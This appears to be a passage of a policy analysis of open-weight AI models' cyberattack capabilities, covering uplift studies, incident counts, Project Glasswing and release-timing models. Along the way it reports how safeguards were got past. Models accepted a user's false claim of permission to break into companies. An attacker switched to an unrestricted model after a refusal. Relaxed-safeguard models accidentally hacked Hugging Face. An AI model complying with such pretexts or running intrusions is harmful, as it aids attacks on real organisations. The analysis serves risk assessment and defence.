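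DeepSeek V4-Pro was also by far the cheapest of these models to run on The Last Ones, but even a hundred cheap attempts will fail if the model can't get past one of the steps.

Martin puts the cost of each successful attack by K3.1 Pro at about $42 and notes that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. If the $42 excludes failed runs, and those cost about the same, an attacker who succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts would spend about $140 per success.

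K3.1 Pro's price advantage is smaller than DeepSeek V4-Pro's. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The model also uses more tokens than is typical for comparable models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it generated 150 million on the company's general index, against a median of 87 million.

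Models that can run on a home computer lag further behind. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the general performance of frontier models within a year.

### Why open-weight developers catch up so quickly

People have suggested that open-weight developers train on closed models' outputs, train their existing models further, and learn from published research. The evidence is strongest for further training of existing models.

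Developers first train a base model on a vast amount of text and code, which is usually the most expensive stage. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions and carry out tasks, partly through practice. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more computing power used in post-training. K3 was well below the frontier in July, but three months later K3.1 Pro matched June's best closed models on AISI's cyber ranges.

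Z.ai appears to have done something similar. VentureBeat's *GLM-5.3 is here with advanced cyber capabilities* reports that the company built GLM-5.3 on GLM-5.2's base model and improved it through extensive post-training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. But the published model sizes don't fit this account. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists GLM-5.3 at 320 billion parameters, while eWeek lists GLM-5.2's base model at 700 billion, and further training doesn't normally change a model's size. One of the figures may be wrong, or Z.ai may have done more than retrain the old model, so Moonshot's case is the clearer example.

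Post-training on this scale takes a lot of computing power, so governments use chip controls to try to slow it. Anyone with enough computing power and skill could train the published weights of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 further, so testing a published model doesn't show how capable versions trained from it could become.

Distillation, or training on a closed model's outputs, probably explains less of the recent progress in security. The Decoder suggested in July that it could explain K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a developer copying Claude's answers would collect plenty of ordinary code and few exploits. The resulting model would do well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench, as K3 did. But a developer that hadn't trained its model much on security would get the same pattern.

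The skill of the later models, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro, is harder to explain by distillation. If filters kept exploits out of the copied answers, the models must have learned much of that skill from something else, such as practice. Distillation could still have helped indirectly by making them better programmers, and the companies' accounts don't rule out its use in post-training.

Published research must help to some extent, because developers everywhere read the same papers. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also published a paper describing how it used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve the model's reasoning. Moonshot also uses reinforcement learning, on a much larger scale. Any time the paper saved Moonshot is hard to estimate, because its engineers might have found a similar method themselves.

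Closed developers can make distillation harder by filtering answers and banning accounts, and they can publish less of their research. Neither measure would stop Moonshot or Z.ai from giving their existing models more practice.

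## Whether test results carry over to real attacks

Kimi K3.1 Pro can take over a small simulated network for about $42, but that result doesn't show how many real companies attackers will use it to break into. That number also depends on how much the model adds to what attackers could already do, and the harm depends on what they do once they are inside. People debating AI and security often don't separate these questions, so they treat a test score as a forecast of damage.

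Researchers call what a model adds for an attacker its uplift:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose a model can complete a certain attack 60% of the time. A novice who would always fail alone could succeed up to 60% of the time by using it, while an expert who already succeeds 90% of the time may only work faster.

Harm depends on more than the success rate:

expected harm = number of attempts × success rate × damage per success

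AI can increase the harm from cyberattacks by making attempts cheaper. An attacker who tries 1,000 organisations and gets into 1% of them has 10 victims. At the same success rate, an attacker who can afford to try 20,000 has 200. Most tests don't measure this effect because the tester sets the target, while a real attacker can give up on a difficult company and try an easier one.

### RAND's two studies

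RAND, a US non-profit research institute, measured how much AI helped people with a set of challenges, then gave the same challenges to AI agents and got very different results.

The first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised controlled trial commissioned by AISI that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. In the trial, 157 people below expert level attempted three chains of challenges, each representing a whole attack. Half could use AI chatbots. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background.

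Most of the uplift estimates in RAND's trial were not statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. RAND divided its 157 participants by skill as well as by access to AI, so each group probably had about 40 people. With groups that size, chance alone can move the difference between two success rates by up to 22 points in either direction.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the chatbot seemed to give people enough basic skill or motivation to get started. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. People using an open-weight model with its refusal training removed would not have lost time this way.

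In the second study, published in June 2026, RAND gave the challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a Claude model write and run programs on the user's computer. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. Claude Code solved every challenge for less than $20 in total.

| | Trial with people | Study of agents |
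|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 157 people, half of them with chatbots | Claude Code, with minimal human oversight |
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody completed them | The agents solved all of them |

RAND concluded that attacks out of reach for non-experts in 2025 were now possible for anyone who could install Claude Code. The second study included no novices, so RAND inferred this from how little guidance the researchers gave. That inference is reasonable for these challenges, but a real novice would also have to choose a victim, avoid the police and find a way to profit, which neither study tested.

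Between the studies, newer models replaced older ones, agents replaced chatbots, and people did much less. The smaller human role may have mattered a good deal. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that people often held the AI back in a hacking competition by giving it poor instructions or too little context. Agents that directed themselves came second overall, ahead of most human teams. The chatbots of 2025 may therefore have been capable of more than RAND's participants got out of them.

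Data from another competition seem to suggest the opposite. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day event run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less skilled teams did worse. Unless the organisers assigned AI use at random, the two groups may have differed in other ways. Weak players may also have held their agents back by trying to direct them, which would fit RAND's results.

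Skill still makes a difference among real attackers. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports what Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, found in AI logs from attackers' own machines. Novices produced working malware but could do little to improve it. Skilled attackers got far more sophisticated results from the same kinds of tools. The models' safeguards gave little protection against either group.

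RAND tested closed models, but in the same month as its second study Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which matches Opus 4.6 on single security tasks.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case of a test result carrying over. OpenAI had relaxed its models' safeguards for an evaluation, and by Biasini's account the models combined several real vulnerabilities to get in. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that benchmarks and expert assessments had already led Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. The accident shows that models can succeed outside networks built for testing, though one case can't show how often they would.

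Criminals can use AI to attack many organisations at once. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes an operator who used 12 AI agents to target organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Acronis sells security products, so it has an interest in publicising such cases. Targeting an organisation also doesn't necessarily mean breaking into its systems.

Many capabilities that look alarming in a test are only one part of an attack. Nathan Lambert makes this point in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) about the Firefox exploits that Epoch AI's researchers produced with GLM-5.3. Such an exploit harms only people who visit a website the attacker controls, so the attacker still has to set up the site and get victims to visit it.

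### Signs of a rise

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used scaffolds that security professionals had built for authorised testing. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

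Three weeks earlier the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months. Martin (2026) also reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of vulnerabilities companies were finding. Both statements can be true. If attackers switch to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, AI-assisted attacks become more common while the total stays the same. The agency may also have received more reports in those three weeks.

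The NCSC's view also depends on what its staff and the victims notice. The agency says current scaffolds are easy to detect, so defenders probably spot a larger share of attacks that use them than of attacks by careful human intruders. If attackers switch to software that is harder to detect, the number of detected attacks could fall even as the real number rises.

Japan's figures count breaches whether or not AI was involved, so they wouldn't rise merely because attackers switched tools. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52. Many of these attacks may have involved AI, but the count doesn't show how many. It could also overstate the number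 of separate attacks, since many customers of a shared supplier may each report the same break-in.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Such a warning is good evidence that the campaigns exist, but it doesn't show how many succeeded or how many there were a year earlier.

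*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is the best public source for a comparison over several years. It lists 289 publicly reported attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it, and grades 146 as confirmed, 110 as having strong evidence and 33 as suspected. Miessler built it to find out how much attackers really use AI (*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, 2026).

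| Year | AI assisted a person | AI ran some or all of the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| 2025 | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 98 | 79 | 177 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200 attacks, two and a half times as many as 2025. AI ran at least part of 66 of the 97 attacks added so far, about two thirds of the rise. So the ledger records attackers using AI for different purposes as well as more often.

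The ledger can include only attacks that somebody noticed and published, a limit stated on its front page. Security companies may have been keener to write about AI in 2026 than in 2024, which would make the rise look steeper than it was. The ledger has only one independent publisher for 201 of the 289 attacks. It covers fraud as well as break-ins, and all five attacks listed for 2023 used faked voices or faces, which have little to do with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

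But the ledger must also miss a great deal. If AI played a part in only a quarter of the breaches reported in Japan during those 16 days, those breaches alone would outnumber the operations the ledger lists for the whole world in 2026. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the ledger counts each operation once, however many victims it has.

The heavy workload of companies that help victims is weaker evidence. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some firms can't keep up with a rise in attacks and blame AI, though others disagree. Frightened companies may also be asking for help more often, which would keep security firms busy even if attacks had not increased.

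### Signs of little change

In June and September 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults about cyber incidents. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one. Unlike the ledger, a poll doesn't depend on a security company deciding to publish, or on anyone knowing whether the attacker used AI.

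Its main weakness is timing. The NCSC dates the rise from September and the Japanese figures are from October, so the second poll came too early to detect most of what followed. People also can't report a break-in at their bank or electricity company if they never hear about it.

Small changes are also hard to detect in a poll. If 10% of adults had experienced an incident and each poll had 1,000 respondents, the share would have to rise to nearly 13% before pollsters could be confident that the change wasn't due to chance. Even a one-fifth increase in the number of victims could go unnoticed.

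The security firm VulnCheck tracks which vulnerabilities attackers exploit. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of recorded vulnerabilities more than doubled, mostly because of AI, while the share exploited stayed near 1.4%, which looks reassuring at first.

But if the total doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number of exploited vulnerabilities doubles too. By mid-November the year's total had passed 100,000, and 1.4% of that is 1,400. The total for 2025 was less than half as large, so the same share of it is under 700. The steady percentage is therefore only weak evidence that little has changed, and may even be evidence of a rise.

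The count of newly recorded vulnerabilities known to have been exploited is also a poor measure of the number of attacks, because attackers may use one vulnerability against a single company and another against thousands. The current figure may be too low, since attackers may already be exploiting some of the newest vulnerabilities unnoticed, or may start to later. It also misses much of the activity that worries the NCSC, which involves familiar weaknesses.

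Some sceptics, Epoch AI noted in June, had played down Mythos Preview because the release of GPT-5.5, which they thought was about as capable, had caused no disaster. That is weak evidence about open-weight models, because OpenAI could monitor GPT-5.5 and ban people who misused it. Epoch AI thought wide access to Mythos-level capability would probably lead to many more successful attacks unless companies patched much faster.

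GLM-5.3 is a better test of the sceptics' case. In early autumn, Lambert argued that this open-weight model had matched Mythos, and that little had visibly changed even though its weights had been public for over a month. He concluded that publishing Mythos itself in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk.

October then brought serious vulnerability disclosures and more reported hacks, and some people called it "Black October". On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that calling the outcome "fine" might understate a period of turbulence. He still expected companies to cope, at considerable expense. The month did not refute him, because disclosing a vulnerability is not the same as attacking with it. But a month without visible damage had been too short a test, because attackers need time to adopt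 a model and victims need time to discover that someone has broken in.

Most of the evidence of little change comes from before October and most of the evidence of a rise from September onwards, so both can be right if attacks increased in the autumn. The Japanese figures and the NCSC's statement make that likely, though neither shows how large the increase was worldwide or how much of it AI caused.

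### Which models the attackers used

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released, so it matters whether attackers are using open-weight or closed models. The public record doesn't establish how many attacks used each. The ledger names no model in 170 of its 289 cases (59%), and its summary figures don't divide the other 119 into open and closed.

Even a perfect count of the 119 attacks would leave a wide range for the open-weight share of all 289. If 100 of the 119 involved only closed models and 19 involved open-weight ones, that share could be anything from 7% to 65%, depending on the models used in the other 170.

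The named cases are also unlikely to be typical. Of the ledger's 27 entries for 2024, eight have ChatGPT in their labels and none has an open-weight model. OpenAI can search its own records for misuse and publish what it finds, but nobody keeps such records for a model on an attacker's private server. A case can earn the ledger's "confirmed" grade through a provider's usage data, which is easier to get for a closed model.

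The Talos logs have a similar bias. They show heavy use of closed models through tools such as Claude Code and Codex, but the researchers were looking for traces left by cloud-based AI, so they would mostly miss an attacker who ran GLM-5.3 on private hardware. In one case, they saw an attacker give up on a model that refused a task and finish it with another model without that restriction.

The NCSC says attackers use both "cheap, capable open models" and illegally resold access to other models. It attributes their lower costs largely to hacking scaffolds combined with either of these. It lists open models first but doesn't say how much attackers use each. The rise it describes began around the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, which fits the view that open-weight models contributed. But the scaffolds could have caused a similar rise with either kind of model. Miessler tracks 154 scaffolds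 that anyone can download, and attackers have used 14 of them in real operations.

If most attackers are using closed models, the autumn's damage came mainly from failures in those models' safeguards, which their developers can still try to fix. That would weaken the case that publishing weights has already done serious harm. Published weights could still be dangerous, because attackers who lose access to a closed model can switch to an open-weight one. To estimate how much open-weight models add to the harm, researchers would need to know how many attackers switch after a developer bans them, and how much less effective their attacks become.

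### What good practice would stop

The NCSC attributes the rise to attackers using known weaknesses faster and more cheaply. It says it has not seen attackers exploit any new weaknesses, and that the programs their AI agents run give them nothing a typical attacker wouldn't already have. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient, and thinks it unlikely to change their goals much. The agency says ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

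This counts against the strongest version of the fourth premise, that the capability now overwhelms any defence. There could still be many victims, because AI leaves organisations less time to install missing patches and correct other mistakes. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten access key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an attacker's agent can now find in minutes. Organisations that used to get away with such mistakes may no longer, even if attackers learn no new methods.

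The agency's reassurance also covers only attacks from one autumn. Moonshot didn't publish the weights of K3.1 Pro until November, so most of the attacks the NCSC had seen by the 24th probably involved weaker open-weight models. Better models may find more vulnerabilities that no one has patched yet. Installing every available patch would not keep out attackers who exploit them, though separating important systems and keeping backups would still limit the damage.

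## What defenders gain from a head start

A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. Preparation time is the period in which defenders can use a capability before it is available without safeguards. For a closed model, this period begins when the developer gives defenders access and ends when an equally capable open-weight model comes out, or earlier if attackers get an equivalent some other way.

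A head start is worth having only if defenders can finish fixing vulnerabilities before it ends. Suppose finding the vulnerabilities takes one month, writing and testing patches takes two, and getting people to install them takes another two. A six-month head start would then leave a month to spare. With a four-month head start, the patches would exist, but many machines would still lack them when attackers caught up.

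### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, that gave about 50 organisations a head start of this kind. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month*. The programme favoured organisations whose software many others rely on, because a patch from one of them can protect millions of people.

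Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of that severity in its own systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Mozilla controls Firefox's code and sends updates to users itself, but many other open-source projects depend on volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

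The work after the scan was slower. Someone had to reproduce each flaw, look for an existing fix and write a report for the project's maintainers. The maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since most of the reports were recent.

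Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). In October it merged Glasswing with a scheme that lets security professionals use its models with fewer safeguards, creating three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

### How many flaws maintainers fixed

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results "a staggering failure". As of 2 November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed. Maintainers had been told of another 4,866, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

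The 217 is best compared with the number of flaws Anthropic had reported, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. Critics often compare it with the 37,966 findings on Anthropic's dashboard, but most of those are only candidates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them.

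| Count | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dashboard, 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| VulnCheck, from the ledger of 2 November | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |
| Anthropic's count, late November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The May figures come from dashboard text quoted by Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, and the late November figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The ledger probably undercounts fixes. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that its total in September was already less than half the dashboard's, 202 against 421. Anthropic also updates the ledger rarely and in bulk.

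Neither count covers the whole programme. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own software. The partners found most of the 10,000 serious flaws announced in May, so outsiders can't measure what may be Glasswing's largest benefit.

Even by Anthropic's figures, open-source software has fared poorly. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled between May and November, but the number still unfixed tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of that backlog is new, since more than half of VulnCheck's 4,866 entries were added to the ledger after early September. Some maintainers may therefore have had only weeks to respond.

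To get around its shortage of human reviewers, Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. It has also released a scanner that maintainers can use to check their own projects. Both measures move the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports by early November. He rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity, so he confirmed a far smaller share than the 94.2% of candidates that Anthropic's outside reviewers had confirmed. One project can't establish the true rate, especially one as heavily examined as curl, but a maintainer who has to reject three out of four reports has less time for real flaws. Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers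 rated only 51.3% that way.

Companies that own the code they scan have moved faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. A head start therefore seems to help most when one organisation can find a flaw, fix it and distribute the update.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it could credit to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but a programme that gets flaws fixed before attackers find them would produce the same low number.

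The ledger's 1,654 duplicates are more worrying. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding goes unreported, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw, and maintainers had patched 18 of the ledger's flaws before Anthropic reported them. If other researchers can find these flaws independently, some attackers probably can too. Defenders can then run out of time to fix a particular flaw long before an equally good open-weight model appears.

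### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April 2026, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 7 May it launched GPT-5.5-Cyber and a programme for trusted partners (Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026)). OpenAI calls its defensive effort Daybreak. In June it made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and less likely to refuse requests, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI also started Patch the Planet, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to improve open-source software.

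Glasswing's first partners had a model that the public could not use. OpenAI's partners had a less restricted version of GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so their advantage over an attacker depended on how well the public version's safeguards worked. But the public release also let organisations too small or obscure to become trusted partners use GPT-5.5 for ordinary defensive work from the first day.

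### The jump in serious disclosures

When a company makes a vulnerability public, the flaw usually gets a CVE record, an entry in an international catalogue of known flaws. Epoch AI (2026) counted the CVE records that 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, published for high- and critical-severity flaws. Before Mythos Preview, the most they had published in one month was about 490. They published around 1,550 in June 2026 and around 2,500 in July.

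Across all publishers, serious records rose from 2,926 in March to 4,125 in June and 8,492 in October, then fell slightly to 7,995 in November, according to Epoch AI's data.

The whole increase can't be attributed to Glasswing and Daybreak. Epoch AI thinks it is almost certainly due in part to flaws becoming easier to find, but more people may also have been looking for them. Other models can find vulnerabilities too. The dates are also publication dates, and partners were already using Mythos Preview before the April announcement.

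Software companies generally publish these records when they have a fix, so the surge is a sign that they used their preparation time. But it also meant their customers had more fixes to install. The number of serious flaws made public each month nearly tripled between March and October, and most IT departments presumably did not add staff at the same rate.

### After a fix becomes public

Open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's researchers call this delay the patch gap. During it, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw in the version users are still running.

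GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits, which cost about $1,000 each, took advantage of this gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the exploits worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The researchers had spent more than $100,000 in total, including on preparation and early trials, so an attacker starting from nothing would probably need more than $1,000 for the first success. The researchers spent a similar amount on Chrome without success. They reported a flaw to Mozilla, which released a fix on 27 October.

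Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days for each exploit. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, and to release them faster. They don't say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

The experiment shows a drawback of programmes like Glasswing. Each public fix protects the people who install it but may help attackers target those who haven't. If a head start produces thousands of fixes but people install them no faster than before, some users could be in more danger for a while.

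Disclosure deadlines involve a similar trade-off. By convention, researchers publish a vulnerability 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that is sooner. In January 2027 Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day period for high- and critical-severity flaws. A shorter period gives attackers less time to find an unpatched flaw independently, but it also gives volunteers less time to fix it.

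### Whom withholding delays

Glasswing's results show what some defenders did with their head start, but not how much longer attackers had to wait because Anthropic withheld the model. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) argues that a restriction delays only those who can't get a comparable model elsewhere, and formalizes that idea mathematically.

The model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal weights, buy resold access or use a rival's AI model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread over many organisations, often with little money. Defenders and sophisticated attackers each wait for an adequate substitute, and each group's chance of getting one is the same every week.

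In Commey's illustrative baseline, the average wait for a substitute is about 13 months for sophisticated attackers and 17 months for defenders. Opportunistic attackers have almost no chance of finding one on their own. These assumptions give the following chances after a year.

| Group | Chance of having a substitute after a year | What immediate release would add |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
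| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points |

Withholding the model therefore hinders opportunists more than the most dangerous attackers. It also hinders defenders who aren't on the developer's list. When sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than those defenders do, the restriction gives the attackers an advantage in access. Release could still be the worse choice, because opportunists might do more damage with the model than the excluded defenders could prevent.

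Commey weighs these effects by comparing four policies: keeping the model behind a controlled service, giving it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publishing at once with safeguards, and publishing at once with few restrictions. Each policy's score is its benefits to users minus the expected harm, with a further deduction for losses that nobody can reverse once the weights are public. In this scoring, harm grows faster than the gap between attackers' and defenders' capabilities.

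In the baseline, early access for defenders scored slightly higher than immediate publication with safeguards, and much higher than permanent control. Commey then tested 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen of the assumptions. Publishing with safeguards scored best in 43.6% of them, early access in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent control scored best in 32.3% of cases, almost as often as publishing with safeguards. Permanent control did better when opportunistic misuse was severe.

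The model also gives the chance that a period of early access will be useful, meaning that a typical defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

chance = m ÷ (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s) × w))

Here m is the rate at which selected defenders put protection in place, s is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, and w is the length of early access in years. In Commey's baseline, defenders need 4.8 months on average to put protection in place. The last column below replaces the attackers' 13-month wait with six months, which is closer to the measured lag of open-weight models.

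| Length of early access | Attackers wait 13 months on average | Attackers wait 6 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 9% |
| Six months | 60% | 50% |
| One year | 70% | 55% |
| No limit | 72% | 56% |

On these assumptions, the two-week delay before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights would give little protection. Anthropic's figure for patching a serious flaw is also two weeks, so the delay would leave no time to install the patch. Lengthening early access from six months to a year adds little, because by then many attackers have found another model. Halving the time defenders take to patch would help more, raising the six-month figure in the last column from 50% to 69%.

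Commey warns that nobody has measured how long a given attacker needs to get a usable substitute, which is not the same as the lag between model releases. The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but an open-weight release reaches attackers, defenders and opportunists on the same day. If most substitutes arrive that way, withholding disadvantages defenders less than the model suggests, but it also stops affecting opportunists once the release comes.

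### How long defenders should have a model to themselves

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats release as a game in which an AI company decides how many weeks to give a new model to defenders alone. A defender and an attacker then race over the same vulnerabilities. The attacker has to find a flaw and produce an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw and then write, test and release a patch. The game assumes users take about nine more weeks to install the patch, based on the software industry's average repair time of 63 days.

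Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on the model it has. The researchers couldn't measure these chances directly, so they used estimates that five AI personas, playing different kinds of security expert, made from benchmark results. Adding the average times for each step gives these results for a single flaw.

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender releases a patch |
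|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to both sides makes both faster, but the attacker gains more. The defender gains an advantage only when it alone has the better model. The paper's main result is therefore that defenders benefit from a lead in capability and gain little when both sides improve together. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 per round and left the defender's losses almost unchanged.

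With two vulnerabilities, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks back to 0.27. With one vulnerability, the best length was 12 weeks. Some head start beat immediate release in 80% to 95% of the simulations in which the researchers varied the estimated probabilities. The case for a head start is therefore much firmer than the case for any particular length, which also depends on an assumed cost of delay to the company.

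Some simplifications favour the defender, who can see everything the attacker does, while others make the attacker more dangerous than a real one, who would have to consider costs. For open-weight models, a more important simplification is that the attacker keeps the old model until the head start ends, and no rival can release a better one in the meantime. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between companies to future work. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so 168 days is about as long as a developer could expect a head start to last.

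The game also has a single defender, who gets the new model on the first day. Most real defenders were not Glasswing partners and benefit only from the patches that partners and maintainers release, so the game probably overstates how much a head start for a few dozen organisations can help everyone else.

### If open-weight models catch up anyway

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He wrote in June, after the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance) warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

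Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave the models vague instructions and told them he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Neither was still a frontier model by June, and Uren believes an open-weight model running on the man's own computer could have done the same work. Uren thinks governments should put less effort into restricting frontier models and more into improving security.

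He is right about routine break-ins, because open-weight models could already assist with them and restricting a newer model can't remove that ability. But Glasswing concerned a higher level of capability, which open-weight models had not reached in June. GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in exploit tests, became available for download in late August, nearly five months after Glasswing began. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November, after seven months. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in far less time than that, but many volunteer projects needed longer.

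Better security is also a weak alternative to restriction, because it takes time and restriction can provide some. The objection to restriction gets stronger as open-weight models take less time to catch up with closed ones. If they matched each new closed model within two weeks, few defenders could patch anything before then, and withholding models would mostly inconvenience the defenders it was meant to help.

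### If the capability is in the whole system

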